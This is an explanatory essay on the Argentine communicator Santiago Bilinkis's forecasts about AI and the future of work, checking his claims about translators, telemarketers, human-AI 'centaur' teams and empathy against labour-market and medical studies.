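# Santiago Bilinkis on AI, automation and the future of work in Latin America

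## Who Santiago Bilinkis is and how his view of work has changed

Santiago Bilinkis is an Argentine economist, entrepreneur and science communicator. For about a decade he has used books, radio, corporate events and online videos to tell Spanish-speaking audiences that artificial intelligence will take over much of the work people do today. Automation matters a good deal in Latin America because many people there work informally, outside labour law, payroll taxes and social insurance, and have little to fall back on if they lose their jobs. Bilinkis came to the subject from running a company rather than from labour economics, and his forecasts have changed as the technology has developed.

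### From office supplies to science videos

Bilinkis graduated in economics with a gold medal from the Universidad de San Andrés, a private university outside Buenos Aires. In 1997 he and Andy Freire founded Officenet, which sold office supplies without physical stores. Ensinck (2026), in *Si la IA generativa mata empleos, la IA Agéntica matará emprendimientos*, recounts how Endeavor, an international network that supports entrepreneurs, chose the two founders at a panel in Chile that had to vote unanimously. The company grew, and the American chain Staples bought it in 2004. According to HiCue Speakers, an agency that represents him, Bilinkis was Officenet's chief executive when it led its market in Argentina and Brazil, and the company became the subject of two case studies at Harvard Business School and one at Columbia. He stayed in corporate life for a few more years, founded the restaurant-booking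 company Restorando and then, with enough money not to need a salary, looked for something else to do. He told an Endeavor audience in June 2026 that it took him 13 years to find out what he liked best.

He also attended Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that runs courses on fast-moving technologies but grants no degrees. *Si los bancos no entienden el dinero digital terminarán como Kodak*, an undated El Cronista interview from after his time there, portrays him as enjoying the discomfort of knowing that a different world is coming and thinking that most people have not noticed.

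Bilinkis lists three books on his website. *Pasaje al futuro* (2014) covers technologies that are changing the world and also discusses the future of work. *Guía para sobrevivir al presente* (2019) is a practical guide to making decisions in the digital age, and he wrote *Artificial* (2023) with the neuroscientist Mariano Sigman. He has also had regular radio columns, but his main outlet now is Futuro en Construcción ("future under construction"), a series of video essays he makes with a team of ten. Each script takes about 20 hours to write and another 20 to produce. Ensinck puts the channel at 40 million views a month, while HiCue Speakers writes of tens of millions of people. The two figures aren't comparable, because one person can account for many views, and neither comes with an independent count.

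Bilinkis's videos and first two books are free, but companies hire him to give about 60 talks a year to prepare them for upheaval. This gives him some reason to describe the upheaval vividly, so it makes sense to check his forecasts against other people's data.

Bilinkis has set out his views on work in those popular books and in talks and interviews, most of which survive as journalists' reports. None of these is a research paper, and he provides no model or data set that readers could use to check his figures. A reporter's paraphrase can also change his meaning, as may have happened with a poll of his radio listeners. La Nación's *En vez de repartir el dinero se podrá distribuir el trabajo* reports that 70% of the listeners said AI would not transform their jobs. El Cronista's *Los robots te van a dejar sin trabajo*, which covers a very similar talk, reports that most listeners believed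 a machine would not do their jobs in the coming years. If both articles describe the same poll, they disagree about what it asked, and the difference matters because whether machines will change people's jobs or take them over is in dispute.

### Tasks, occupations and two kinds of AI

That gap is easier to see with fixed terms. Take the accounts department of a firm that sells stationery.

A *task* is a piece of work, such as checking a supplier's invoice against the order. An *occupation* is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. An accounts clerk, for example, checks invoices, sends reminders to late payers, takes phone calls, and explains odd figures to the manager. *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. If software can handle the invoices and the reminders, two of the clerk's four tasks, exposure is 50%. Exposure doesn't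 predict job losses, because the firm may keep the clerk and collect its money sooner. *Displacement* is the loss of jobs because machines do the work, as when a firm with six clerks installs the software and keeps four.

*Generative AI* means systems that produce text, images or code on request. A clerk might ask for a polite payment reminder, read the draft and send it. *Agentic AI* means systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using tools, with little supervision. If told to collect overdue bills, an agentic system looks up the unpaid invoices, writes to each customer, records the replies and corrects an address that bounced. With generative AI, a person still has to connect the steps. Bilinkis treats the arrival of agents as a new stage because software that can connect the steps too increases exposure to automation, even if it is no better at any single step.

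### The head after the hands: late 2017 at the earliest

The talk reported in La Nación is the fullest early statement of his view. The report is undated, but in it Bilinkis describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the program public in October 2017, so he cannot have given the talk before then.

He said machines had first replaced the more physical jobs and then the manual ones, and would next replace "our legs, our hands and our head", affecting lawyers, doctors and journalists alike. He credited deep learning, which he explained as the ability of machines to learn from their own experience. As proof, he cited AlphaGo Zero, saying that nobody taught it and that after forty days it could beat every human player and the earlier program that had defeated the champion.

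The step from Go to the professions was the weak part of this argument. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result, whereas a lawyer's work offers no comparable way to learn. Bilinkis also overstated the state of AI when he told the audience that some AI systems were already better than any human at designing AI systems. Programs of that period could search for a good neural network layout for a set problem such as recognising images, but people did nearly all the rest of the research.

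His forecast was more careful than his examples. He predicted that present jobs would cease to exist "as we know them" within ten years and that completely new ones would replace them, though nobody could tell what those would be like. In the terms above, the bundles of tasks would be broken up and people would find others. He added only near the end that nobody could guarantee enough work for everyone, and then discussed universal income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He therefore raised large-scale displacement as a possibility, but said we know that occupations will be remade. If he gave the talk on the earliest possible date, the ten years end in October 2027.

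### A milder 2019?

About two years later he seems to have softened. Just after *Guía para sobrevivir al presente* came out, Bilinkis spoke about employment again at an awards event for heads of corporate technology. El Cronista's *Entendieron cómo funciona nuestra mente para que hagamos lo que les conviene* paraphrases him as saying that digitalisation will not eliminate jobs but will require people and companies to rethink how they carry out their tasks. Where the newspaper quotes him directly, he is vaguer, saying that the future "will absorb" many present functions and lead people to others they do not yet know.

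The book he was promoting, *Preparándose para los trabajos del futuro*, is less reassuring than the paraphrase. In an extract that a Colombian insurers' magazine printed, Bilinkis writes that robots are preparing to take many of our current jobs. He thinks the outcome depends partly on the workers. If lawyers refuse to use the machine, clients may well choose it over them. If they work with it as "centaurs", his term from chess for a person who teams up with a computer, he expects most clients to prefer the lawyer. The promise of no lost jobs comes from one journalist's summary, so it would be rash to conclude from it that he changed his mind. The talk and the book agree fairly well that most occupations will change, that some people will lose theirs, and that how many do depends on how people respond.

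### 2023: machines that write, people who stop thinking

A year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bilinkis told executives at a business event that La Nación organised and reported on that they were on the verge of the most important technological change in human history. He said that companies had had three decades to adapt to the internet, and many were still trying, but that they would have less time to adapt to AI. He expected the change within five to ten years, between 2028 and 2033, with serious trouble for firms that failed to adapt.

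Bilinkis still held the conclusion he had drawn from AlphaGo Zero, but his account of how machines learn had changed, and his reason for the conclusion was largely new. He now explained that machines learn by study (millions of X-rays with their diagnoses), by trial and error, and by transferring knowledge from one field to another. ChatGPT had processed the text that people had accumulated on the internet. He said it had no real knowledge but could still produce better work than a human. This is a much better argument for a threat to office jobs than self-taught Go was, because offices produce documents and messages.

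Bilinkis was less precise about the history of AI, saying that the field had made no advances for more than 70 years until machines began to learn around 2015. That leaves out Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, even though he mentions it in his own talks.

In 2023 he worried most that people would lose abilities. For years people had debated whether machines would take over routine tasks, but it was now clear to him that AI's power lay in creating things. He argued that people lose a skill each time they delegate something to a technology, and that if they delegate thinking, they may lose the capacity to think. Workers can suffer this harm without losing their jobs or pay. An accounts clerk who lets software write every letter may, after some years, no longer be able to write a good letter or notice a bad one. This risk also complicates his message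 to workers, since the people who take up AI most eagerly are the ones who run it.

Sigman and Bilinkis call this "cognitive sedentarism" in *Artificial*, which came out the same year. Miranda Baires (2025), in *Artificial. La nueva Inteligencia y el contorno de la humano*, a review for the Salvadoran journal *Realidad*, traces the phrase to the book's chapter on education. Sigman and Bilinkis want people to keep practicing concentration, reading, good use of language, and logical and mathematical thinking, whatever else they hand over to AI.

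In *Artificial*, Bilinkis and Sigman mostly ask questions about work. Miranda Baires's review quotes several: which activities will leave human hands, what jobs will replace them, who can be sure that there will be enough new jobs to make up for the lost ones, and what will happen to wages. A final pair of questions contrasts the old Greek dream of freedom from drudgery with mass structural unemployment and more poverty and inequality. The one claim the review attributes to them is that AI may transform work in a way earlier technologies did not, because it will threaten people's sense of purpose. This would hold even if employment stayed high. The publisher, Penguin Random House, likewise presents the book as a set of reflections rather than predictions. Bilinkis is much more cautious about jobs in this book with Sigman than he has been in some talks.

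### 2026: agents, and who sets the rules

By mid-2025 he was stressing competition between people. In the description of his June episode, *Cómo usar IA para mejorar tu vida personal y laboral*, Bilinkis (2025) warns that not knowing how to use AI could become a real disadvantage and asks what happens if others learn to use it more and better than you.

After AI agents arrived, Bilinkis told more than 4,000 young professionals and entrepreneurs at the Endeavor event in June 2026 that simply asking a chatbot questions no longer made sense. Ensinck reports that he dated the real shift to the end of 2025 and tied it to tools such as Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. A month later he told the Mendoza news site MDZ that the leap had come at the start of 2026, according to Martínez's *La inteligencia artificial será una de las principales palancas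 de presión*. Anthropic had released Claude Code in the first half of 2025, so these slightly different dates probably both mark when Bilinkis found such tools good enough to change how he worked.

Bilinkis was now also warning founders, the group he comes from, who had usually heard from him about opportunity. According to Ensinck's headline, if generative AI kills jobs, agentic AI will kill new ventures. In earlier talks, he had described the risk to employees and professionals, along with established companies that were slow to adapt.

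In the MDZ interview, however, he said that almost four years after powerful chatbots became free or nearly free, 80% of people still didn't use them or used them only in a very basic way, and that companies were slow as well. If that is right, use of AI lags far behind exposure to it, and workers can hardly be displaced faster than employers adopt the tools. The exact percentage deserves little weight. He said in November 2023 that 70% of people didn't understand what AI was, and in June 2025 that 70% weren't using it well. None of these figures comes with a survey that a reader could look up, so they are best read as his way of saying "most people".

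In October, Fleiderman (2026) reported in *Bilinkis sobre la IA* that Bilinkis called AI the most important technological change in history, almost word for word what he had said three years earlier. His newer point was that AI speeds up change so much that companies find it harder to plan. Eight days later, Aponte (2026), in *No quisiera estar en el lugar de nuestros hijos*, quoted his worry for the young and reported that he could not imagine the world two years ahead. He had once given present jobs ten years, and in 2023 he gave businesses five to ten. Although these statements concern different things and do not form a countdown, the period about which he will say anything definite has become much shorter. Saying that he cannot imagine the world in two years is also not a forecast that events can prove wrong.

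His other warning of 2026 goes beyond work. In a podcast interview that Infobae published on 27 November, he said that if people create a species more intelligent than themselves, it is "ridiculous" to think that people will set the rules (Hadad, 2026, *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros*). Sigman and Bilinkis had already written in *Artificial*, before agentic AI, that humans do well to fear whatever surpasses them, since it might decide whether we go "loose, on leashes or caged" (quoted in Miranda Baires). In November he called for regulation, and he thought society still had time to debate the limits.

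## Which jobs he says AI will take, and what "disappear" means

The argument behind Bilinkis's ten-year forecast has four steps:

1. Programmers used to give machines step-by-step instructions. Machines now learn instead.
2. A machine that learns can do mental work as well as physical work.
3. It will do that work better than people.
4. Present jobs will therefore cease to exist in their current form, and unknown new ones will replace them.

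### From learning machines to lost jobs

Office work became vulnerable when machines began to learn from examples instead of following programmed rules. A programmer can automate a task only if someone can state its rules, and people can't state the rules they use to word a tactful letter or spot a shadow on an X-ray. A machine that learns from examples doesn't need them to. Bilinkis went further at an innovation summit, where, according to El Cronista, he said that for the first time humans were not the ones passing on the knowledge. That was true of AlphaGo Zero, but most of the AI that now affects jobs does learn from people. Translation systems learn from human translations, and chatbots learn from human writing. AI should therefore do best in occupations with large written or recorded archives of past work, such as translation, programming and call-centre work.

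His claim about mental work has held up well. An undated El Cronista article on automation after ChatGPT, which does not quote him, describes the same shift from machines that take over repetitive tasks, whether manual or mental, to machines that also take over varied ones, such as legal assistants' case research.

The argument goes wrong at "better than people", where it moves from tasks to occupations. According to La Nación, Bilinkis told an audience that the world's top Go player had called the machine's moves "beautiful", which he took as a sign that computers can innovate as well as calculate. Machines have since beaten people at many tasks that have a clear right answer. But an employer who replaces a worker with a machine must have it do all the worker's tasks or find someone else to do the rest, and a person usually still has to answer for the mistakes. A machine can also displace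 a worker without being better. For example, a hotel that needs its breakfast menu in English may accept a mediocre translation because it is free.

The conclusion also depends on how fast employers adopt the machines and on whether new jobs appear. Bilinkis compares workers to athletes who have qualified for the next Olympics but will learn their sport in a draw five minutes before the start. The comparison conveys the uncertainty well, but it also makes half of the forecast untestable, since nobody can check whether jobs he hasn't described have arrived.

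### Five where there were 5,000

When people say that a job will disappear, they may mean that the same workers will do different tasks, that employers will need far fewer of them, or that nobody will do the job for pay any more. Bilinkis means the second. On the streaming programme *Nadie Dice Nada*, the host Nicolás Occhiato asked him whether to study English or artificial intelligence, and he answered "artificial intelligence, always". He said English teachers and translators had resisted him for years because he kept telling them that their profession would gradually run out of work. An undated report in El Cronista quotes him clarifying that a profession that disappears still has some members, but there will be 5 left where there were 5,000.

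The predicted loss of 4,995 in 5,000 translators is a much stronger claim than his ten-year forecast, which said only that jobs would cease to exist "as we know them". A translator who now corrects machine drafts all day has lost the job in that weaker sense but still has an income. He gave the weaker forecast a date but said only that the loss of translators would happen "gradually".

Suppose each translator produces *g* times as much as now, the total volume of translation grows to *D* times its current size, and clients do a share *s* of it themselves with a machine. The number of translators left is then 5,000 × *D* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *g*.

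| Total volume of translation | Share clients do themselves | Output per translator | Translators left |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | none | 1,000 times as much | 5 |
| unchanged | none | 10 times as much | 500 |
| 5 times as large | none | 10 times as much | 2,500 |
| unchanged | 90% | 10 times as much | 50 |
| unchanged | 99% | 10 times as much | 5 |

If demand stays constant and clients keep hiring professionals, each of the five remaining translators has to produce as much as a thousand did before. It is hard to imagine them doing that while still reading the work they sign. A tenfold productivity gain would be enormous in any office, and it would leave 500 of the 5,000 translators employed. If translation then became so cheap that clients ordered five times as much, 2,500 would keep their jobs.

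So Bilinkis's figure is plausible mainly if clients stop hiring translators. His own example, a device that translates a conversation as it happens, would let them do that. But a tourist who points a phone at a menu would never have hired an interpreter, so that use adds to the volume of machine translation without taking work from a professional. For the figure of 5 in 5,000 to hold, clients must do for themselves nearly all the work they used to pay translators for, including contracts, court hearings and medical records, where mistakes have serious consequences.

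### Translators and language teachers

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023, using differences in Google Translate use. Where use rose by one percentage point more, growth in translators' employment was about 0.7 percentage points lower. They estimate that machine translation prevented more than 28,000 translator jobs from being created over the whole period. This loss began well before ChatGPT, as Bilinkis had been telling translators, but it is a loss of growth, which is far from 5 in 5,000.

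Freelancers seem to have had a harder time. *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff and colleagues, 2025) sorted job postings on a large freelancing platform into 116 groups of skills and compared demand before and after ChatGPT came out. Demand for skills that a chatbot can replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50% below the trend projected without ChatGPT, and jobs lasting one to three weeks fell most. A client can stop using a freelancer by not posting the next job, so freelance markets probably show the effect of AI earlier than payrolls do. These markets also leave out the certified and long-term work that clients are slowest to give up.

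Language teachers face a different threat, which is that people may have less reason to study. Bilinkis thinks spending long hours on a language will benefit people less than learning to use AI. Frey and Llanos-Paredes offer some support for this, as they found that job advertisements asking for foreign languages also grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. But people also learn languages to emigrate, pass exams or talk to their in-laws. A translation app doesn't remove those reasons, though AI tutors might compete with teachers for these students.

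### Telemarketers

Bilinkis told the innovation summit that automation threatens telemarketers more than any other workers. He approved of this because he thinks selling by phone is work for a machine and has "no humanity" in it. That is a judgement about the worth of the job, which many people who dread these calls will share, but it doesn't help the workers who lose their wages.

The best evidence comes from customer support, which resembles telemarketing except that the customer makes the call. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant to one group after another. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents who had it resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced. If the number of calls stayed constant, that gain would let a company do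 the work of 5,000 agents with about 4,350.

Systems that answer customers on their own can do more. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells such agents, so Benioff had a reason to advertise the number. The Swedish payments company Klarna had boasted that its chatbot did the work of 700 people, but it started recruiting human agents again in 2025 because quality had suffered. Customer support still looks like the occupation most likely to end up with far fewer workers, of all those Bilinkis names, though even Salesforce kept more than half of its support staff.

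### Lawyers, doctors and journalists

Bilinkis named these three professions together in the early talk, and La Nación's reporter summed up his message as "nobody will be saved". Here he was mostly predicting that the work would change, since he also expects doctors and lawyers to keep working alongside the machine.

Denmark offers a good test because researchers there can match survey answers to official records of pay and hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including legal professionals and journalists. Chatbots were common in these workplaces by 2024, but users' pay and hours had not measurably changed, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Users saved roughly 3% of their working time. The surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, so they cover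 chatbots and provide little evidence about the agents that later impressed Bilinkis.

Radiology is an example of how an occupation can grow even when a machine outperforms people at one of its tasks. Bilinkis gives reading X-rays as an example of what machines learn well, and computer scientists have been predicting the end of radiologists for about a decade. Deena Mousa (2025) reports in *Works in Progress* that US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. They spend only about a third of their time reading images, and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and colleagues. Hospitals also order more scans when reading them gets faster, so demand can grow along with output.

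Journalists may lose work even if no machine does their job well. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults and found that they clicked on a search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and 15% when it didn't. A newspaper that loses readers this way has less money for reporters, even if the summary depends on what those reporters wrote. Bilinkis's four steps don't include this way of losing work.

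### Layoffs and the jobs nobody offers

US companies still blame few layoffs on AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

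The count of jobs lost to AI can be too high or too low. Some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better to investors than falling sales. Others shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who leave, which hurts those looking for a first job.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed ones, after adjusting for how each firm was doing. Employment of young software developers fell nearly 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The drop was concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Higher interest rates and the technology industry's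 overhiring during the pandemic may explain part of the drop, though comparing workers within firms should remove some of that effect. This is the labour-market evidence that best fits Bilinkis's worry about the young, and the drop would barely show up in Goldman's count.

### Will agents kill new companies?

Ensinck's report of Bilinkis's June 2026 warning to founders is labelled "business models die", which suggests why he expects agents to kill new ventures. A young company often sells one service, such as chasing unpaid bills or designing a web page. An agent lets the customer do this in-house. Like the translator, the founder then has clients who no longer need to hire anyone.

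The online magazine 421 (2026) expects programming to turn from a well-paid craft into a commodity, and reports that new announcements about Anthropic's Claude drive down the shares of companies such as Globant, IBM and Cloudflare. Falling share prices show that investors are afraid, but not that companies are closing, and none of these three is a new venture.

Agents also make it cheaper to start a company. Gutiérrez Peña, Zalduendo and colleagues (2026), in *AI, programming, and validation*, describe founders who use AI to design, test and launch products faster and with less technical skill. If anyone can build a product in a week, more people will start companies, but more of those companies will fail because rivals can copy their products just as quickly.

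The gap between code and finished products suggests that founders should worry more about customers than about building. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. More products are therefore competing for each user. This competition supports Bilinkis's warning better than share prices do, although it implies crowded markets rather than a world without start-ups. The study is also evidence against the thousandfold translator, because a large gain in coding led to a much smaller gain in finished software.

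Customers may be slow to replace their suppliers, too. Bilinkis gave the warning at an event run by Endeavor, which cites McKinsey's finding that about two thirds of companies have not managed to scale up AI and Capgemini's finding that most agents never get past the pilot stage. García Piñeiro, a specialist discussing an experiment on whether an agent can run a whole business, told La Nación (2026) that companies want to control AI but also want it to be free and creative, and that they have not yet found the balance.

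### Will new work make up for the losses?

The undated El Cronista article sets out economists' standard answer to forecasts like Bilinkis's. Someone has to program and supervise the new machines. Automation also lowers costs and prices, so people buy more and companies hire to meet the demand. The article cites Kerstin Hötte, an Oxford researcher who reviewed more than 100 studies and found that technology had mostly moved jobs around rather than destroyed them for good. In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues (2024) show that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940.

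Bilinkis likes to cite telephone operators as a job that machines took. Their history shows that new jobs can make up for lost ones overall while the displaced workers still end up worse off. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied American cities as AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940. Most of the operators' jobs disappeared. Young women who came of age afterwards were just as likely to work as before, because they found work in offices, restaurants and other services. But ten years later, the former operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working at all.

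The same mismatch exists today. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend, more than all the layoffs companies have blamed on AI. But a graphic designer laid off by an advertising agency is unlikely to become an electrician on a building site, and much of the construction work ends when the data centre opens.

The El Cronista article also gives two reasons why this time may differ. The first is that factories took in people who left the land, and services took in people who left the factories, but AI now affects services as well, so it is unclear where workers would go next. This is the strongest argument against relying on the historical record, because Hötte's studies cover decades in which machines could not write a letter. The second reason, falling birth rates, is less convincing, because fewer births mean fewer customers but also fewer people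 looking for work. The article also includes praise for Baxter, a reprogrammable factory robot, as an example of the new automation, but Baxter's maker had closed in 2018 for lack of sales, four years before ChatGPT appeared.

### The ten-year forecast, a year before it falls due

Bilinkis's ten-year forecast period ends in October 2027 at the earliest. If he meant that completely new occupations would replace present ones, the forecast is on course to be wrong. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025) at the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations among American workers had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT came out than it did when computers and the internet spread. Most new work has so far appeared within existing occupations. In the Danish surveys, about 8% of workers had new tasks because of chatbots, including some teachers who now check whether pupils wrote their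 own homework.

He has a better case if he meant that the tasks inside most jobs would change a great deal, as programmers' tasks already have. But in July 2026 he complained that most people barely use AI, which counts against this claim for the workforce as a whole. He told Martínez that many had merely replaced a Google search with a question to a chatbot, and people who use AI this way still do recognisably the same job.

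Most of the careful studies end in 2024 or mid-2025, before the arrival of the agents that Bilinkis regards as the real turning point, so they would not show a sharp rise in displacement during 2026. Agents could also change a great many jobs in the months that remain, but only if employers adopted them far faster than they adopted chatbots.

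## His advice to workers: team up with machines, rely on empathy, keep learning

Since nobody knows what the new occupations will be, Bilinkis advises workers to build abilities that are useful in almost any job. At the innovation summit that El Cronista covered, he called two of them fundamental: working with a machine as a "centaur", and empathy. He also wants people to keep learning all their lives. He was already giving this advice in his early talks, and AI has improved so much since then that parts of the advice are now outdated.

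### Kasparov's mixed chess teams

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls wondering, after his defeat by Deep Blue, what would happen if people and machines played as partners. He tried it in 1998 in León, Spain, against grandmaster Veselin Topalov, with a PC beside each player. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with the computers they drew 3–3 because the machines cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics.

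In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mix of people and computers. Mixed teams beat even the strongest machines, including the chess supercomputer Hydra. The winners were two American amateurs running three computers at once. Kasparov concluded that weak players who worked well with their machines could beat both a strong computer alone and a grandmaster who worked badly with one.

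In his 2019 book, Bilinkis writes that centaurs, teams of a human and a computer, generally outperform both the best humans and the most powerful computers. This fairly described chess in 2005 but was out of date by 2019. At a freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine finished first and the best centaur came third. Kasparov, a leading authority on the subject, still believed that year that the right person could improve on the top machines, and Bilinkis was repeating his view.

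In the León match, the computer helped Topalov more than it helped Kasparov, much as the AI assistant in customer support helped inexperienced agents most. This is good for beginners but bad for experts who earn more because few people can do what they do. When both chess players had a computer, neither gained an edge from having one, and a worker who becomes a centaur likewise stays ahead only until rivals do the same.

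Bilinkis thinks workers who use AI have a head start because most of their rivals don't use it much. He told Martínez that 80% of people make little or no use of it. That figure is plausible worldwide, since Chatterji and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about a tenth of the world's adults used the chatbot weekly in mid-2025. Use is probably much more common among the office workers who come to his talks, which would make their head start smaller.

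### Does the person still add anything?

Humans now contribute little in correspondence chess, even though players have days to think about each move and may consult engines. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, an anonymous poster counts 126 draws and no wins in the world championship final that began in 2022. The post is weak evidence, but the count fits what one would expect if every player had an engine that almost never errs. The remaining human contribution seems to come before the game. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes a new twelfth move that a player prepared well in advance and calls "human inspired and computer confirmed". Engines had missed its strength because it first appears to lose a piece.

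A person could also help by knowing when to overrule the engine. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested this with a simulated team of Maia, a program that imitates human players, and Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. The team could in principle play much better than either member if something chose well between their moves. But a neural network learned to make that choice better than a chess expert did, so people may not keep this job either.

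Outside chess, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average the teams did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. They also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

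Testing Bilinkis's slogan that computer plus human beats computer therefore requires comparing the team with the computer alone, which many studies don't do. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that showing a team is better than its parts requires measuring the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The customer support study, for example, showed that agents worked better with AI, but not that agents using AI did better than AI alone.

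The same gap appears in Bilinkis's main example from the professions. He writes that in October 2018 an AI reviewed contracts against 20 of the best specialist lawyers, got better results and took 26 seconds, compared with their average of 92 minutes. LawGeex, which sold contract-review software, ran the test and published the results in February 2018, eight months before the date he gives. The lawyers and the program looked for legal problems in five non-disclosure agreements, which are among the most standard contracts that companies sign. The program averaged 94% accuracy and the lawyers 85%. LawGeex consulted outside legal scholars, but it chose a task that suited its product. Bilinkis tells the story to encourage lawyers to become "centaurs" who work with AI, but the test didn't include any lawyers using the program. A client who read only these results might reasonably decide not to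 use a lawyer.

Medicine has better tests of teaming up with machines. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 92%. The doctors gained almost nothing from using it, apparently because many treated it like a search engine or stuck to their first opinion.

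The gap has since grown. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system solved 83% of very hard simulated cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials solved 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system solved 80% and the physicians 47%. If a physician works with this system on 100 of the hard cases, he or she can improve the diagnosis only in the 17 that the system gets wrong, and can make it worse in the other 83. The physician is worth consulting on the diagnosis only if he or she corrects more of the system's wrong answers than he or she changes from right to wrong. Few people who get 36 right on their own could do that without a reliable way to tell when the system is wrong.

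A patient may still need a physician to examine them, notice when they are hiding something and take legal responsibility. These are good reasons to expect centaurs in medicine and law for some time, but they differ from the reason Bilinkis took from chess, which was that the team plays better.

### From centaur to manager of agents

Bilinkis doesn't seem to have withdrawn the claim. Miranda Baires's review of *Artificial* doesn't mention centaurs, but it quotes Sigman and Bilinkis as saying that giving AI good instructions would soon be a fundamental skill, which is a more modest way of recommending teamwork with machines.

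His 2023 warning about losing the ability to think is harder to reconcile with the centaur. The 2019 book advised lawyers to delegate the technical side of their work and concentrate on human connection. If people lose the skills they delegate, as he now argues, a lawyer who follows this advice will gradually become unable to check the machine's work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports signs of such a loss at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI was 22.4%. The comparison wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the drop, but a drop of that size would matter to patients.

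By June 2026 his advice had become more ambitious. Ensinck sums up the change as a move from asking questions to leading hybrid teams of people and agents. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes a similar change in chess, from people who choose moves with a machine's help to people who direct increasingly independent machines. The newer role probably describes programming in 2026 better than the old centaur does. But a manager of agents has to recognise bad work, and people have usually learned to do that by doing the work themselves. If companies give junior tasks to agents, it is unclear how the next generation of managers will learn this skill.

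Bilinkis thinks the main obstacle to working with machines is ego. He compares an AI joining a company to Lionel Messi joining a football team, which he says is bad news only for a player who insists on being the one star. But a team fields only eleven players, so Messi's arrival is also bad news for the player he sends to the bench, who may not have an ego problem.

### Empathy, and who will pay for it

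According to La Nación, Bilinkis told an audience that no doctor would beat a computer on knowledge, but that he would want to hear bad news about his health from a person. He adds in the 2019 book that he would leave a doctor who refused to consult an AI. He calls empathy humanity's secret weapon, because people can put themselves in one another's place.

AI is very good at writing kind messages, even though, as far as anyone knows, it feels nothing. A doctor who feels for a patient may not show it in a reply. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from an online forum and had health professionals rate the answers without knowing who wrote them. The raters judged 45% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, against under 5% of the doctors'. The comparison was uneven because the doctors were volunteers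 writing short replies in their spare time, but later comparisons mostly agree. Howcroft and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 of them in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* and found chatbots ahead on empathy in 13.

Tu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a randomised comparison in which actors playing patients consulted either primary care doctors or AMIE, a Google AI system. The actors rated AMIE higher on nearly every quality, including empathy. However, they communicated by text chat, which suits a language model but prevents doctors from using voice, facial expression and touch. None of these studies covers the situation Bilinkis describes, in which a frightened person receives a diagnosis face to face.

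His preference for a person is nevertheless common. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the supportive messages, but the researchers told some readers a person had written them. Those readers found the messages more empathetic, and people who wanted emotional contact usually chose a human. Bilinkis is therefore right that many people value a human source for its own sake. But readers also rated a message lower when they suspected its supposed human author had used AI. So a centaur doctor who lets the machine draft comforting words may lose the advantage that empathy was supposed to provide.

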